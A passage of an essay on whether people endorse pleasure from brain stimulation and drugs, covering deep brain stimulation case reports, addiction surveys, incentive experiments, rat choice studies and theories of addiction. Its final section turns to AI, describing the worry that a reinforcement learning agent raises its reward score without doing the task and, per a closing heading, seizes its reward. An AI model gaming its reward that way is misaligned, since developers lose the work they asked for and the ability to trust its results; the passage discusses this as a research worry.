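The best-known request for more current came from a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) uses his case to discuss whether there should be a limit on happiness from an electrode, and Nautilus describes the case in detail. The electrodes had been in his nucleus accumbens for a few years when the battery needed replacing. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik then tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of 10 at each one.

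| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | near normal | near normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control, and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the battery last longer. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that a person should leave room for natural changes in mood. The patient gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

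He was not euphoric when he made the request, as he had been at higher settings. He was at 3 volts, in a fairly ordinary mood, and remembered a better one. He asked for only a little more than 3 volts, because he had found 5 unpleasant. In this he was more like the mice that seemed to keep their self-stimulation at a certain rate than like the popular idea of a wirehead. But he had spent only a short time at 4 volts, and could not know how several weeks there would affect his work, his spending or his relationships.

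Synofzik and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes in degrees, and that a small change of setting can turn a healthy good mood into hypomania. They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make even healthy people happier. They objected on practical grounds, because there was little evidence of benefit, the possible harm was severe and the treatment was expensive. Cost is a weak reason for refusing this man, since he already had the electrodes and a higher voltage would only have drained the battery faster.

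They also argued that patients do not decide how to set a pacemaker. Lone Frank points out in Nautilus that the comparison is imperfect, because few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Still, a patient who knows best how a setting feels may be the last to notice how it is making them behave. A trial of a slightly higher setting, with a relative watching and a date for turning it down again, would have addressed both concerns better than a refusal did.

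### Happiness without a cure

In 2007 the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman whose compulsions had not lessened after surgery. But one setting of the stimulator made her feel very happy, and she asked him to leave it there. Denys replied that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and that he would switch the device off. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered stimulation for depression, holds a similar view. She told Nautilus that she brings patients from minus 10 up to 0, and that the rest is their responsibility.

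The argument for Denys's decision is that the woman's life had not improved. If her rituals still filled the day and kept her from working or seeing friends, the stimulation made her happy without giving her anything to be happy about. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. He thought they would refuse to spend their lives attached to it, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. The woman's stimulator offered even less than Nozick's machine, since it supplied only a mood, without the experiences.

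But if no setting relieved her compulsions, her alternative to artificial happiness was to have the same compulsions and be miserable as well. A person can know that her happiness comes from a battery and still reasonably prefer it. Denys would have had a stronger case if another setting had been likely to treat the illness.

Her request is harder to interpret than the German man's because she made it while the current was producing the happiness. It would have been more useful to ask her after Denys had switched the current off. If she had still wanted the setting back, she would have been judging it from memory, in her ordinary state of mind. Even then, a doctor might have mistaken a wish to escape her misery for approval of the new mood.

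### A patient who controlled her own current

Mayberg warns that stimulating the reward system will produce people "who demand more and more current". Neither of these patients did so, but an earlier one had. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a middle-aged American woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat unbearable chronic pain. She could switch on the current and adjust it herself using a control.

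According to Nautilus, she soon found the stimulation erotic, and she enjoyed it most when she turned it up almost to full power and pressed the button repeatedly. Over the next two years she spent whole days stimulating herself, lost interest in her husband and children, and often neglected to wash. She continued even though the stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm several times, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Eventually, her family pressed her to get help.

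No case since Heath's patients has resembled Olds's rats more closely. But her pressing does not show that she approved of it. Portenoy and colleagues reported that she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time demanded it back soon afterwards. So at least some of the time, she was much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

It matters that she controlled the current herself. Each press delivered current at once, as it did for Olds's rats, whereas the German man received a steady current and had to ask a neurologist for more. Her electrode was also in a different place, and some of her pressing may have been for pain relief. One case is not enough to tell which of these differences was responsible. Still, such cases may be rare today more because doctors control the current than because patients would use it with restraint.

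### What patients with OCD thought of their hypomania

Doctors publish cases like these because they are unusual. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens at a hospital in Amsterdam. Seven had been hypomanic for about two days after a change in stimulator settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of them had enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer. Two thought their energy and high spirits had been a bit "too much".

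These patients' approval is more convincing than that of the woman who asked Denys to leave her setting alone, because they were judging hypomania after it had ended and she was still in it. But two days is hardly long enough to run up debts or ruin a marriage, and the patients knew the episode had done them little harm. They could also wish the mood had lasted without endorsing everything they might do in it. The researchers had chosen participants for the variety of their experiences, sometimes on a therapist's recommendation, so seven in 18 is not an estimate of how common hypomania is.

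In OCD it can also be hard to distinguish hypomania from recovery. After an adjustment to her stimulation, one woman cleaned her whole house in a day, which she would normally have been too frightened to do. Her partner asked what was the matter with her. She had lost her anxiety, had enormous energy and felt confident about everything. Five patients reported a stronger sex drive. Three thought their natural desires were returning after years of illness, while the other two felt the change was not normal and did not suit them.

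All 18 patients preferred to have the stimulation, including the seven whose symptoms had not improved enough to count as a response. They were approving of the treatment as a whole. Fear of relapse may also have contributed, since some of the patients who had not responded felt worse with the current off than they had before the operation. Many patients also worried less about everything, including changes they did not welcome. One man had become sloppy and was surprised to find that he did not mind. His indifference, like Vicki Dillon's on ropinirole, is weak evidence of approval.

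Their partners were often less happy. One man called himself as he was before the operation "Adrian 1" and as he was after it "Adrian 2", and said that his wife had found Adrian 2 very difficult to live with. He had stopped being afraid of his boss and had begun refusing unpleasant work, which he regarded as an improvement. A partner may object because the patient is behaving badly or has simply stopped giving in.

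### Patients who did not notice, and patients who felt like someone else

Some patients cannot approve or disapprove of hypomania because they do not know they have it. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's who moved much better after surgery and had no complaints. Their families reported that their behaviour had become harmful, which the doctors would have missed if they had asked only the patients. Doctors adjusted the settings, and the hypomania went away while the movement stayed good.

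Other patients notice a change and feel estranged from themselves. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's. One woman, who had become manic and impulsive after surgery and had attempted suicide, felt as if she had been watching somebody else. "I can't be the real me anymore," she said, and her children told her they did not recognize her. Nine days after the surgery, she had walked 10 kilometres to an appointment and on the way bought a backless dress unlike her usual clothes.

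A patient can also enjoy the change and regret what it leads to. A 54-year-old woman felt 15 years younger after her operation, and so strong that she tried to move a pool table. She ruptured a disc and spent two months in a wheelchair. She blamed the stimulation for making her feel so good that she attempted something she could not have done at 21.

Gilbert and colleagues found that estrangement depended on how patients had felt about their illness. Eight of the 13 who had felt alienated by Parkinson's felt estranged at least some of the time after surgery, compared with none of the four who had not found the disease intrusive. With so few patients, chance could produce such a split about one time in 20. The researchers do not think that stimulation alone causes estrangement, and more patients felt restored to an earlier self than felt they had lost one. One man said that the device had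 allowed him "to be what I am", but he also had bouts of uncontrollable emotion in which he felt he had lost his true self. A patient can endorse one effect of a treatment and disown another, as Hannah did with pramipexole.

### Choosing to be manic

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received subthalamic stimulation for three years. He became manic and grandiose, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. His doctors could restore his mood and judgement by changing the settings, but then he could not leave his bed. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), by Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, reports that as his disease progressed, the range of settings that gave him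 both reasonable movement and a sound mind narrowed until no such setting was left.

He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but in his right mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the ward and was legally committed there.

His choice doesn't show that he endorsed the mania, because he had to accept or reject movement and mania together. Meier and D'Sa think he wanted relief from his Parkinson's symptoms. He may also have remembered the mania with pleasure, as most of the Amsterdam patients remembered their hypomania. If he would have preferred movement with a normal mood, which his doctors could not provide, he only tolerated the mania so that he could move, as the 67-year-old Londoner seems to have tolerated hypersexuality.

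In Frankfurt's terms, a person who endorses a desire wants it to move him to act. The Dutch patient endorsed having the current, but he agreed to live on a ward where other people could stop him from acting on many of his manic desires. There is no sign that he wanted to act on the desires the current would cause.

### Which judgement should count

Under the law in England and Wales, which Meier and D'Sa use as their example, people can decide about their treatment if they can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. When a patient with a stimulator fails this test, Meier and D'Sa recommend turning the device off if it was on, or on if it was off, and testing the patient again. On that approach, the decision the Dutch patient made with the current off should stand, because he was not competent to decide with it on.

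That seems right, although he was not in a neutral position when he decided. A man lying rigid in bed may give too little weight to the harm mania would do him. But he was choosing between immobility and mania, and he knew both from experience. He was not manic when he chose, and he had regained enough insight to see what the mania had done.

The harder cases are those in which a patient is competent in both states and wants different things in each. Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to proceed:

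- Follow the preference the patient expresses in their usual state, since they will probably have to live with the result in that state.
- Follow the latest decision, which gives the patient most time to think and is closest to what happens now.
- Follow the earliest decision, although this would need a change in the law and gives the patient least time to think.
- Record the patient's reasons in one state, show them to the patient in the other, and ask whether they change anything.
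- Alter the options until the patient chooses the same one in both states.

They do not call any of these options the best. Showing patients their earlier reasons would be the most thorough, but a patient who still disagreed after hearing both sides could not settle the matter from a neutral state, because the current is always either on or off. A stimulated patient may also be unable to tell which of their reasons come from the current.

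Meier and D'Sa had in mind decisions about other treatments, such as whether a patient with a stimulator should have cancer surgery. Some of their proposals work less well when the decision is about the current itself. Following the patient's preferences in their usual state is circular, because the decision will determine which state is usual. Following the latest decision gives great power to whoever last changed the setting. Changing the options is more promising, and the 3-volt compromise was an attempt to do this, but the Dutch patient had no options left to change.

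Philosophers also disagree about whether approval should come before a change or after it. David DeGrazia, and Jan-Christoph Bublitz with Reinhard Merkel, give authority to the later judgement, provided that the person understands how the change came about and approves of it. The Australian factory supervisor was happy with his new mood but denied that the current had anything to do with his mania, so his approval would count for little in judging that episode. Merkel and other colleagues had earlier argued that the person must approve in advance, when most patients have not yet experienced the current.

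The Dutch patient is unusual because he had already experienced the mania when he agreed to live with it. His decision therefore deserves more weight than a first-time patient's consent or a manic patient's enthusiasm. But as Meier and D'Sa point out, consent normally includes the ability to withdraw it. Once he was on the ward with the current on, he could no longer competently withdraw his consent, and somebody else had to decide when to switch the current off and ask him again.

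## Whether people with drug addictions want to stop

Doctors decide how much current a brain stimulator delivers, but most drug users set their own doses. There are also far more drug users than people with brain stimulators. An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 per cent of the world's population aged 15 to 64, not counting alcohol and tobacco (UN News, 2026). Researchers can therefore use national surveys and large experiments, as well as case reports, to find out whether people want what drugs do to them.

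### Who tries drugs and who becomes dependent

By 2024, 47.5 per cent of Americans aged 12 or over had tried marijuana, 14.7 per cent cocaine and 2.3 per cent heroin, according to SAMHSA, the US health agency that runs the country's annual drug survey. About half had smoked a cigarette.

Many of the nearly 98 per cent of Americans who have never used heroin have not had the chance to try it, and others fear arrest or an overdose. SAMHSA reports that in 2025, 82 per cent of Americans had used nicotine or alcohol, which are legal for adults and easy to buy. Few people therefore seem to refuse a drug simply because it acts on the brain's reward system.

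Hibbard refuses methamphetamine because he predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his marriage. For most drugs, that prediction would be wrong about most users. In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large American sample to estimate how many users of four drugs become dependent. The ten-year figures in the table come from a passage of the study quoted by the reference site Drug Policy Facts.

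| Drug | Dependent within 10 years of first use | Dependent at some point in life | Time by which half of cases have begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 years |

Nicotine is the exception, and its early effects are also the most misleading. Two-thirds of users eventually become dependent, but after ten years about five in six are still not dependent and might reasonably think they are safe.

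An Australian survey produced much higher estimates for other drugs. *Conditional probabilities of substance use disorders and associated risk factors* (2018) puts users' lifetime risk at 50.4 per cent for stimulants, 46.6 per cent for opioids, 37.5 per cent for alcohol and 34.1 per cent for cannabis. It counted all substance use disorders, a broader category than dependence, which probably explains much of the difference.

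A person's risk may be far from the average. Smith and Grisel (2026), in *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, review evidence that people who find their first doses more rewarding and less unpleasant are more likely to develop a substance use disorder. In one study of adolescents, feeling relaxed after the first inhaled cigarette strongly predicted later dependence. People can't learn how they will react to a drug without taking it, so they get the most useful information about their risk only after they have started taking the drug.

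### Experiments on the experience machine

Dan Weijers tested Nozick's prediction by describing a version of Nozick's experience machine to students, and 84 per cent refused to connect (*Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, 2014). Philosophers have often taken this reaction as evidence that people value contact with reality and not just pleasant experiences.

It could also be evidence that people prefer to keep the life they have, a tendency called status quo bias. To separate the two explanations, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to a machine by mistake and that their whole life so far had been a simulation. They could stay connected or return to reality. He told some of them nothing about their real life, others that they were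 really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

| Real life outside the machine | Chose to stay connected |
|---|---|
| Not described | 46% |
| Prisoner | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist | 50% |

The prisoner's case shows only that people will accept an illusion to avoid misery. The artist's case is more informative, because the real life was luxurious and half the students still turned it down. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, nearly all of them would probably have left.

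Status quo bias may not be the whole explanation. Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone they knew, so some students may have stayed partly out of loyalty to friends and family, even simulated ones. Weijers tried to remove both influences by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine without knowing it. Fifty-five per cent chose the machine.

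People's choices also depend on the form of the technology. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that about three in ten people would connect to the machine, but about half would take a pill that had similar effects but, unlike the machine, would not cut them off from the world.

Although these choices are imaginary and involve no craving, they help to explain why someone might refuse a drug before trying it and defend it afterwards. The drug may have changed the person's desires, but some of the reversal could happen without that, because the drug has become part of the life the person would have to give up.

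### What smokers and other drug users say

Most smokers say they want to stop. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (2024), by VanFrank and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 67.7 per cent of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About 53 per cent had tried in the past year, but only 8.8 per cent had succeeded. Even more smokers regret starting. *The Near-Universal Experience of Regret Among Smokers in Four Countries* (2004), by Fong and colleagues, found that about 90 per cent said they would not have started if they could live their lives again.

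Surveys of alcohol and other drug use seem to show that most people with addictions don't want to stop. In 2025, 44.6 million Americans aged 12 or over had a substance use disorder, according to SAMHSA (2026). The agency estimates that 47.2 million people needed treatment, including some who no longer had a disorder because they were being treated. Only 16 per cent of those 47.2 million received any. Among adults with a disorder who went untreated, 94.5 per cent neither sought treatment nor thought they should get it. That is 34.9 million people, according to the Addiction Policy Forum's *2025 National Survey Shows Declines in Substance Use Disorders*.

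Much of the contrast arises because the surveys describe different people. SAMHSA's definition of a substance use disorder excludes nicotine, so the 44.6 million do not include smokers with no other drug problem. Most of those people have a disorder involving alcohol or marijuana, and 54.1 per cent of them have a mild one, meaning they meet two or three of eleven criteria. Someone who often drinks more than intended and needs more alcohol than before to feel its effects could qualify, and may have no strong reason to seek treatment.

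People with more severe substance use disorders are more likely to think they have a problem. *Treatment Use Among U.S. Adults with a Substance Use Disorder* (2025), which used data from 2022 and 2023, reports the share of people who had ever thought they had a problem with alcohol or drugs.

| Severity | Alcohol use disorder | Drug use disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 23.2% | 26.1% |
| Moderate | 42.8% | 34.6% |
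| Severe | 67.3% | 60.0% |

The figures for severe disorders are close to the share of smokers who want to quit. But a third of people with a severe alcohol disorder had never thought they had a problem, so mild cases cannot account for all the apparent lack of concern. In the same analysis, 94.5 per cent of untreated adults saw no need for treatment, the same as in 2025. This may be a coincidence, because changes to the questions make the years incomparable, according to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*.

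The surveys also ask different questions. A person can want to stop drinking without wanting treatment, just as most smokers who try to quit want to stop but don't use counselling or medication. Among adults with alcohol or drug problems who thought they should get treatment but didn't, 82.5 per cent said they should have been able to handle the problem on their own.

In the same group, 68.4 per cent said they were not ready to stop or cut back. These people thought they should get help for their drinking or drug use but wanted to continue, at least for now. The survey allowed several answers, so the same person could give both reasons. A yes-or-no question about wanting to stop would hide this conflict. Some of the smokers who say they want to quit probably mean eventually.

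Practical obstacles can also keep people out of treatment. Among adults who saw a need for treatment, 40.5 per cent did not know how or where to get it, and 34.9 per cent feared consequences such as losing a job, a home or custody of their children. Worldwide, one in nine men with a drug use disorder is in treatment, compared with one in 23 women, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Drug Report 2026*. It seems unlikely that men are more than twice as willing to stop as women, so treatment figures are a poor measure of whether users want to stop.

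### Paying for help to stop

People can easily say they want to quit, so a better test is whether smokers will give up money or freedom to make themselves stop. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which to deposit their own money for six months. If a urine test then showed that they had stopped smoking, they got the money back. Otherwise, it went to charity.

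A smoker who cared only about money would not sign such a contract, because the best possible outcome was getting the deposit back without interest. Eleven per cent of those offered the contract signed it. Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they signed, were 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test at six months. The difference persisted in a surprise test at a year, when money was no longer at stake.

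American employees were similarly reluctant to risk their own money. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), Scott Halpern and colleagues compared two kinds of programme. One offered about $800 for quitting, and the other offered $650 plus the return of a $150 deposit. Ninety per cent of smokers offered the reward programme accepted it, but only 13.7 per cent of those offered the deposit programme did.

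Frank Schilbach tested demand for sobriety more directly in *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), an experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. The drivers visited an office each day and took a breath test. Some could choose between a fixed payment and a scheme that paid 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they did not. About a third chose the scheme even when the fixed payment was 150 rupees, giving up at least 30 rupees a day to have a reason not to drink.

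These drivers did more than express a wish. They expected to want alcohol later and paid to make themselves less likely to act on that desire, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by wanting a particular desire not to be the one that moves them. The Filipino smokers who signed did much the same.

The refusals are harder to interpret. Some of these smokers may have been content to go on smoking. But a smoker who desperately wants to quit and expects to fail also has a good reason to refuse, since they would probably lose their money and keep smoking. Poverty or distrust of the bank could also lead someone who wants to quit to refuse. The experiments therefore show that a minority of users will pay to resist their own desires, but give only a lower limit on how many would like to resist them.

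### Heroin on prescription

If people with drug addictions want as much of their drug as they can get, an unlimited supply should lead them to take more and more. Some countries have come close to testing this. Since 1994, Swiss clinics have prescribed pharmaceutical heroin to people whom other treatments have not helped. Patients inject it under supervision, typically two or three times a day, and most trials in other countries have done much the same.

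Doses level off when patients are given heroin as treatment. In *Diacetylmorphine versus Methadone for the Treatment of Opioid Addiction* (2009), a Canadian trial by Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues, patients could receive up to 1,000 mg of heroin a day but took about 392 mg on average. After a year, 88 per cent of patients assigned to heroin were still in treatment or had stopped using illicit opioids, compared with 54 per cent of those assigned to methadone, a slower-acting opioid taken by mouth.

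Patients were not as free as Olds's rats, because doctors had to approve each dose and too much heroin stops a person breathing. Still, they could have asked for more than they did. Their doses levelled off, more like the mice that seemed to aim for a certain rate of self-stimulation than the Finnish woman who worked her way up to 10,000 mg of levodopa a day. This does not refute Redish's model, in which the learned value of a drug keeps rising, because the model predicts how strongly a user prefers the drug to other things, not how much they take at a time.

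In *Feasibility, Safety, and Efficacy of Injectable Heroin Prescription for Refractory Opioid Addicts* (2001), Jürgen Rehm and colleagues followed 1,969 Swiss patients and found that those who stayed in treatment longer were more likely to go on to treatment aimed at abstinence. More than 70 per cent stayed for over a year. The patients who moved on chose to try to live without heroin when they could have kept receiving it legally, so staying in treatment does not necessarily mean that someone wants to remain addicted. However, those who stayed longest may have been more stable to begin with.

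A secure supply removes much of what makes heroin addiction miserable, such as the search for money, the risk of arrest and the fear of withdrawal. Some users who say they want to stop may mainly want to escape these problems. Patients in these programmes no longer face them and can judge the drug itself, and they evidently come to different conclusions about it.

### Rats that can choose something else

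Olds's rats and most rats in drug experiments had little else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir and colleagues in Serge Ahmed's group in Bordeaux gave rats an alternative. One lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats could have only one on each trial, and 94 per cent preferred the sweet water.

Neither a higher dose of cocaine nor a long history of escalating use reversed the preference. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), Cantin and colleagues found that fewer than 15 per cent of even the heaviest-using rats went on choosing cocaine. That minority resembles the minority of human users who become dependent, and chose cocaine even when hungry and offered sugar instead.

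In *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and another rat, instead of sweet water. One lever delivered methamphetamine or heroin, and the other opened a door to another rat for a minute. The rats, including those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction, almost always chose the other rat. They began to prefer the drug only when the researchers delayed the meeting or punished them for choosing the other rat.

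These experiments count against the idea that a drug's effect on dopamine makes it irresistible. The same rats took the drug readily when there was no alternative, so the experiments do not show that they had stopped wanting it. Timing also favoured the alternatives, because a rat tastes sweet water at once, while an injected drug takes some seconds to reach its full effect. Venniro's experiment showed that a delay can change what rats choose.

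The rats were also usually sober when they chose. In *Choosing Under the Influence* (2016), Vandaele and colleagues in Ahmed's group shortened the interval between choices so that cocaine from one choice was still active at the next. The rats then shifted towards cocaine, apparently because the drug reduced their interest in the sweet water. Rats can't approve or disapprove of their desires, but their preference depended on whether the drug was active when they chose. The judgements of some patients on dopamine agonists also seem to depend on whether the drug is active.

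Human users respond to alternatives too. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* (1994), Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave people with cocaine dependence vouchers for goods whenever their urine tested negative for cocaine. Seventy-five per cent completed 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of patients who received the same counselling without vouchers. The vouchers were worth far less than what many of these people had already lost to addiction. They may have worked because they arrived promptly and reliably, whereas the larger benefits of stopping come later and are less certain.

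### Recovery without treatment

About a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam in 1971 became addicted to narcotics, mostly heroin that was cheap and very pure. Lee Robins interviewed veterans after they came home and later reviewed the results in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993). Only 5 per cent of those who had been addicted relapsed within ten months, and 12 per cent relapsed within three years, counting brief relapses. Few had received treatment. But they had left behind the war, their suppliers and the places where they had used the drug, which most people trying to quit cannot do.

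Recovery is also common among people who stay at home, though slower. In a companion study on remission, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated that 84 per cent of people with nicotine dependence eventually recover, as do 91 per cent with alcohol dependence and 99 per cent with cocaine dependence. Half of those with cocaine dependence recovered within about five years, and half of those with nicotine dependence within about 26. Holton and Berridge note that most addicts recover by their mid-thirties, often with minimal help.

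In SAMHSA's 2025 survey, 30.6 million American adults thought they had had a problem with alcohol or drugs at some time, and 73 per cent of them considered themselves recovered or in recovery. These figures are self-reported and leave out anyone who has never admitted to a problem. Far more people, 44.6 million, nearly all of them adults, met the criteria for a substance use disorder in the past year alone.

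All these estimates are probably too optimistic. According to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), the survey excludes homeless people outside shelters and residents of jails, mental hospitals and long-term care hospitals, groups in which severe addiction is likely to be more common. Surveys also miss people who have died of an overdose. And someone counted as recovered from dependence on one drug may still be dependent on another. But these errors would have to be enormous for lifelong addiction to be the usual outcome.

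### Compulsion by a brain disease

William James quoted an alcoholic who said that if a cannon were constantly firing between him and a keg of rum, he could not stop himself from walking in front of the cannon to get the rum. In the modern version of this view, the compulsion lies in the brain. Alan Leshner, then head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued in *Addiction Is a Brain Disease, and It Matters* (1997) that prolonged drug use changes the brain in lasting ways, and that use which begins voluntarily becomes compulsive.

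The evidence for the changes in the brain is good, but it does not show that addicts have no control over what they do. Holton and Berridge quote a popular book's claim that willpower has nothing to do with addiction because nobody can consciously control the dopamine system. They reply that people have little control over their perceptual system either, yet can still decide how to act on what they see. They also point out that a real alcoholic would walk around the cannon or wait for a lull in the firing.

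Airline pilots and anaesthetists whose employers have caught them using drugs must pass frequent random tests or lose their jobs, and Holton and Berridge report that they are remarkably good at giving up. They have more to lose and more support than most addicts, so their success rate would not apply to everyone. But their success does show that many addicts can stop when their reasons are strong and clear enough.

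Defenders of the disease view can accept this. People with Tourette's syndrome can often suppress their tics for a time, and nobody thinks the tics are therefore a free choice. A disease that only weakens self-control is compatible with the evidence from vouchers, recovery and sober pilots. But then "compulsion" no longer means that the person could not have done otherwise, and drug use no longer proves that the user was helpless.

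On the strong version of this view, a person's drug use is not evidence of whether they endorse it, because they would have taken the drug either way. Frankfurt's willing addict could exist, but only as someone who happened to approve of what the disease made them do.

### Addiction as a choice

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addicts choose drugs voluntarily, through the same process everyone uses to make choices, and that drugs make this process unusually harmful. People can compare the options in front of them today or compare whole patterns of living. A drug can be the better option every day and still lead to the worse life, because each dose lowers the value of later days.

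For example, suppose the value of a day depends on n, the number of the previous ten days on which the person took the drug. A day with the drug is worth 10 − 0.6n, and a day without it is worth 8 − 0.6n.

| Drug days in the last ten (n) | Value of a day with the drug | Value of a day without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |

Taking the drug always makes that day better by 2 units, so someone who considers only today will take it every day and end up with days worth 4, compared with 8 for someone who never takes it. Quitting makes life worse at first, because the first sober day is worth only 2, and sober days aren't worth more than 4 until the fifth.

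This person judges today's choice correctly and has no irresistible craving, yet would sincerely say that they wanted to stop. The example also explains why stopping gets easier when something makes the long-term pattern vivid, such as random drug tests for pilots, or immediately rewards a sober day, as vouchers do. The example fits the evidence on recovery well. Heyman argues that most people who remain addicted also have another psychiatric illness, which might leave them with fewer good alternatives.

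Holton and Berridge's objection about relapse after withdrawal also applies here, and Heyman has a partial answer. After a long period without the drug, the choice is again between 10 and 8, and a former user can treat the next dose as an exception. But this answer does not explain why former users might feel an intense desire for the drug when they see a pipe or an old dealer, even while believing that one dose would be a disaster.

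On Heyman's account, people with addictions want the drug today but reject the life that those daily choices add up to. Whether they seem to want to stop then depends partly on how the question is put. The same smoker would honestly accept an offer of one more cigarette and honestly say in a survey that they want to quit.

### Strong wanting and self-control

Holton and Berridge think both views are incomplete. They accept that drugs cause abnormally strong desires by sensitizing the wanting system, and that people can sometimes resist these desires. A person weighs an ordinary desire, such as wanting to see the Pyramids, against other desires when deciding what to do. An addictive desire works more like an intention the person has already formed, which leads to action unless something stops it.

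People can resist addictive desires through self-control, but it takes effort. Smokers on a plane, for example, put off smoking until the flight is over. Resisting for months is much harder, because the person has to succeed every time a cue sets off the desire, and one failure may be enough for a relapse. Holton and Berridge therefore describe addictive desires as very difficult but not impossible to resist.

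This account explains the smoking figures better than the others do. Two-thirds of smokers want to quit, but fewer than one in ten manage it in a year, as we would expect if people could refuse any given cigarette but found it hard to refuse all of them. It also explains why the rickshaw drivers would pay for an incentive to stay sober, since such an incentive is only useful to someone who has some control but not full control.

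The account is less convincing for people who don't think they have a problem. Many people with severe disorders seem to believe that their drinking is harmless, and strong wanting alone does not produce that belief. It is also hard to tell a desire that a person narrowly failed to resist from one they did not try to resist, so the theory can explain almost any relapse after the fact.

Of the accounts considered here, this one most easily accommodates Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because it separates what people want from what they value. Craving or taking a drug would then not mean that a person approves of using it. Attempts to quit and money paid to avoid temptation would be better evidence of what the person approves of.

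### What the drug does for the person

The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has also worked as a therapist, argues that people in addiction often have reasons for using drugs that scientists and philosophers overlook. Drugs relieve pain, loneliness and memories of abuse. For someone with no job, home or close relationships, the long-term benefits of stopping may be small or unlikely. In her view, people in addiction all keep using drugs even though it does them great harm, but their reasons differ from one person to another.

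One of those reasons is ignorance. In *Denial in Addiction* (2016), Pickard argues that some users do not know that drugs are causing their problems, even when it is obvious to others. To see the cause, a person has to connect the habit with harms that may appear much later, and has strong motives not to. This would explain why some people with severe disorders have never thought they had a problem. Their approval of the drug is uninformed, because they do not know that they are choosing it over their health.

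Identity can be another reason not to stop. In *Addiction and the Self* (2021), Pickard describes people who think of themselves as addicts and whose friendships and daily routines depend on drugs. If they stopped, they would lose their sense of who they are, with nothing certain to replace it. De Brigard's students, who had no addiction, were also reluctant to give up the only life they knew.

The rats that gave up heroin for company and the veterans who recovered after leaving Vietnam both support Pickard's emphasis on alternatives. Her account is harder to test than the others because it allows so many explanations that some combination will fit almost any user. But it makes one clear prediction, that people who use the same drug and have similar cravings should differ greatly in how readily they stop, depending on what else their lives offer.

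Whether a person endorses their drug use can depend on the alternatives available. A man who takes heroin because nothing else dulls his memories may approve of taking it, even after reflecting on it with full knowledge of the harm. If effective therapy and a safe place to live would lead him to stop, he approves of heroin only as the best option he has, and he could consistently wish for a life in which he had no use for it.

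## What the human cases imply for artificial agents

Someone deciding whether to take heroin has health, work and friends to lose, but AI researchers have worried most about an agent whose only goal is reward. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, stands in for something the developers want, such as a tidy room or an accurate summary. A capable agent might find a way to raise the score without doing the task.

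### Why a reward-maximiser would seize its reward

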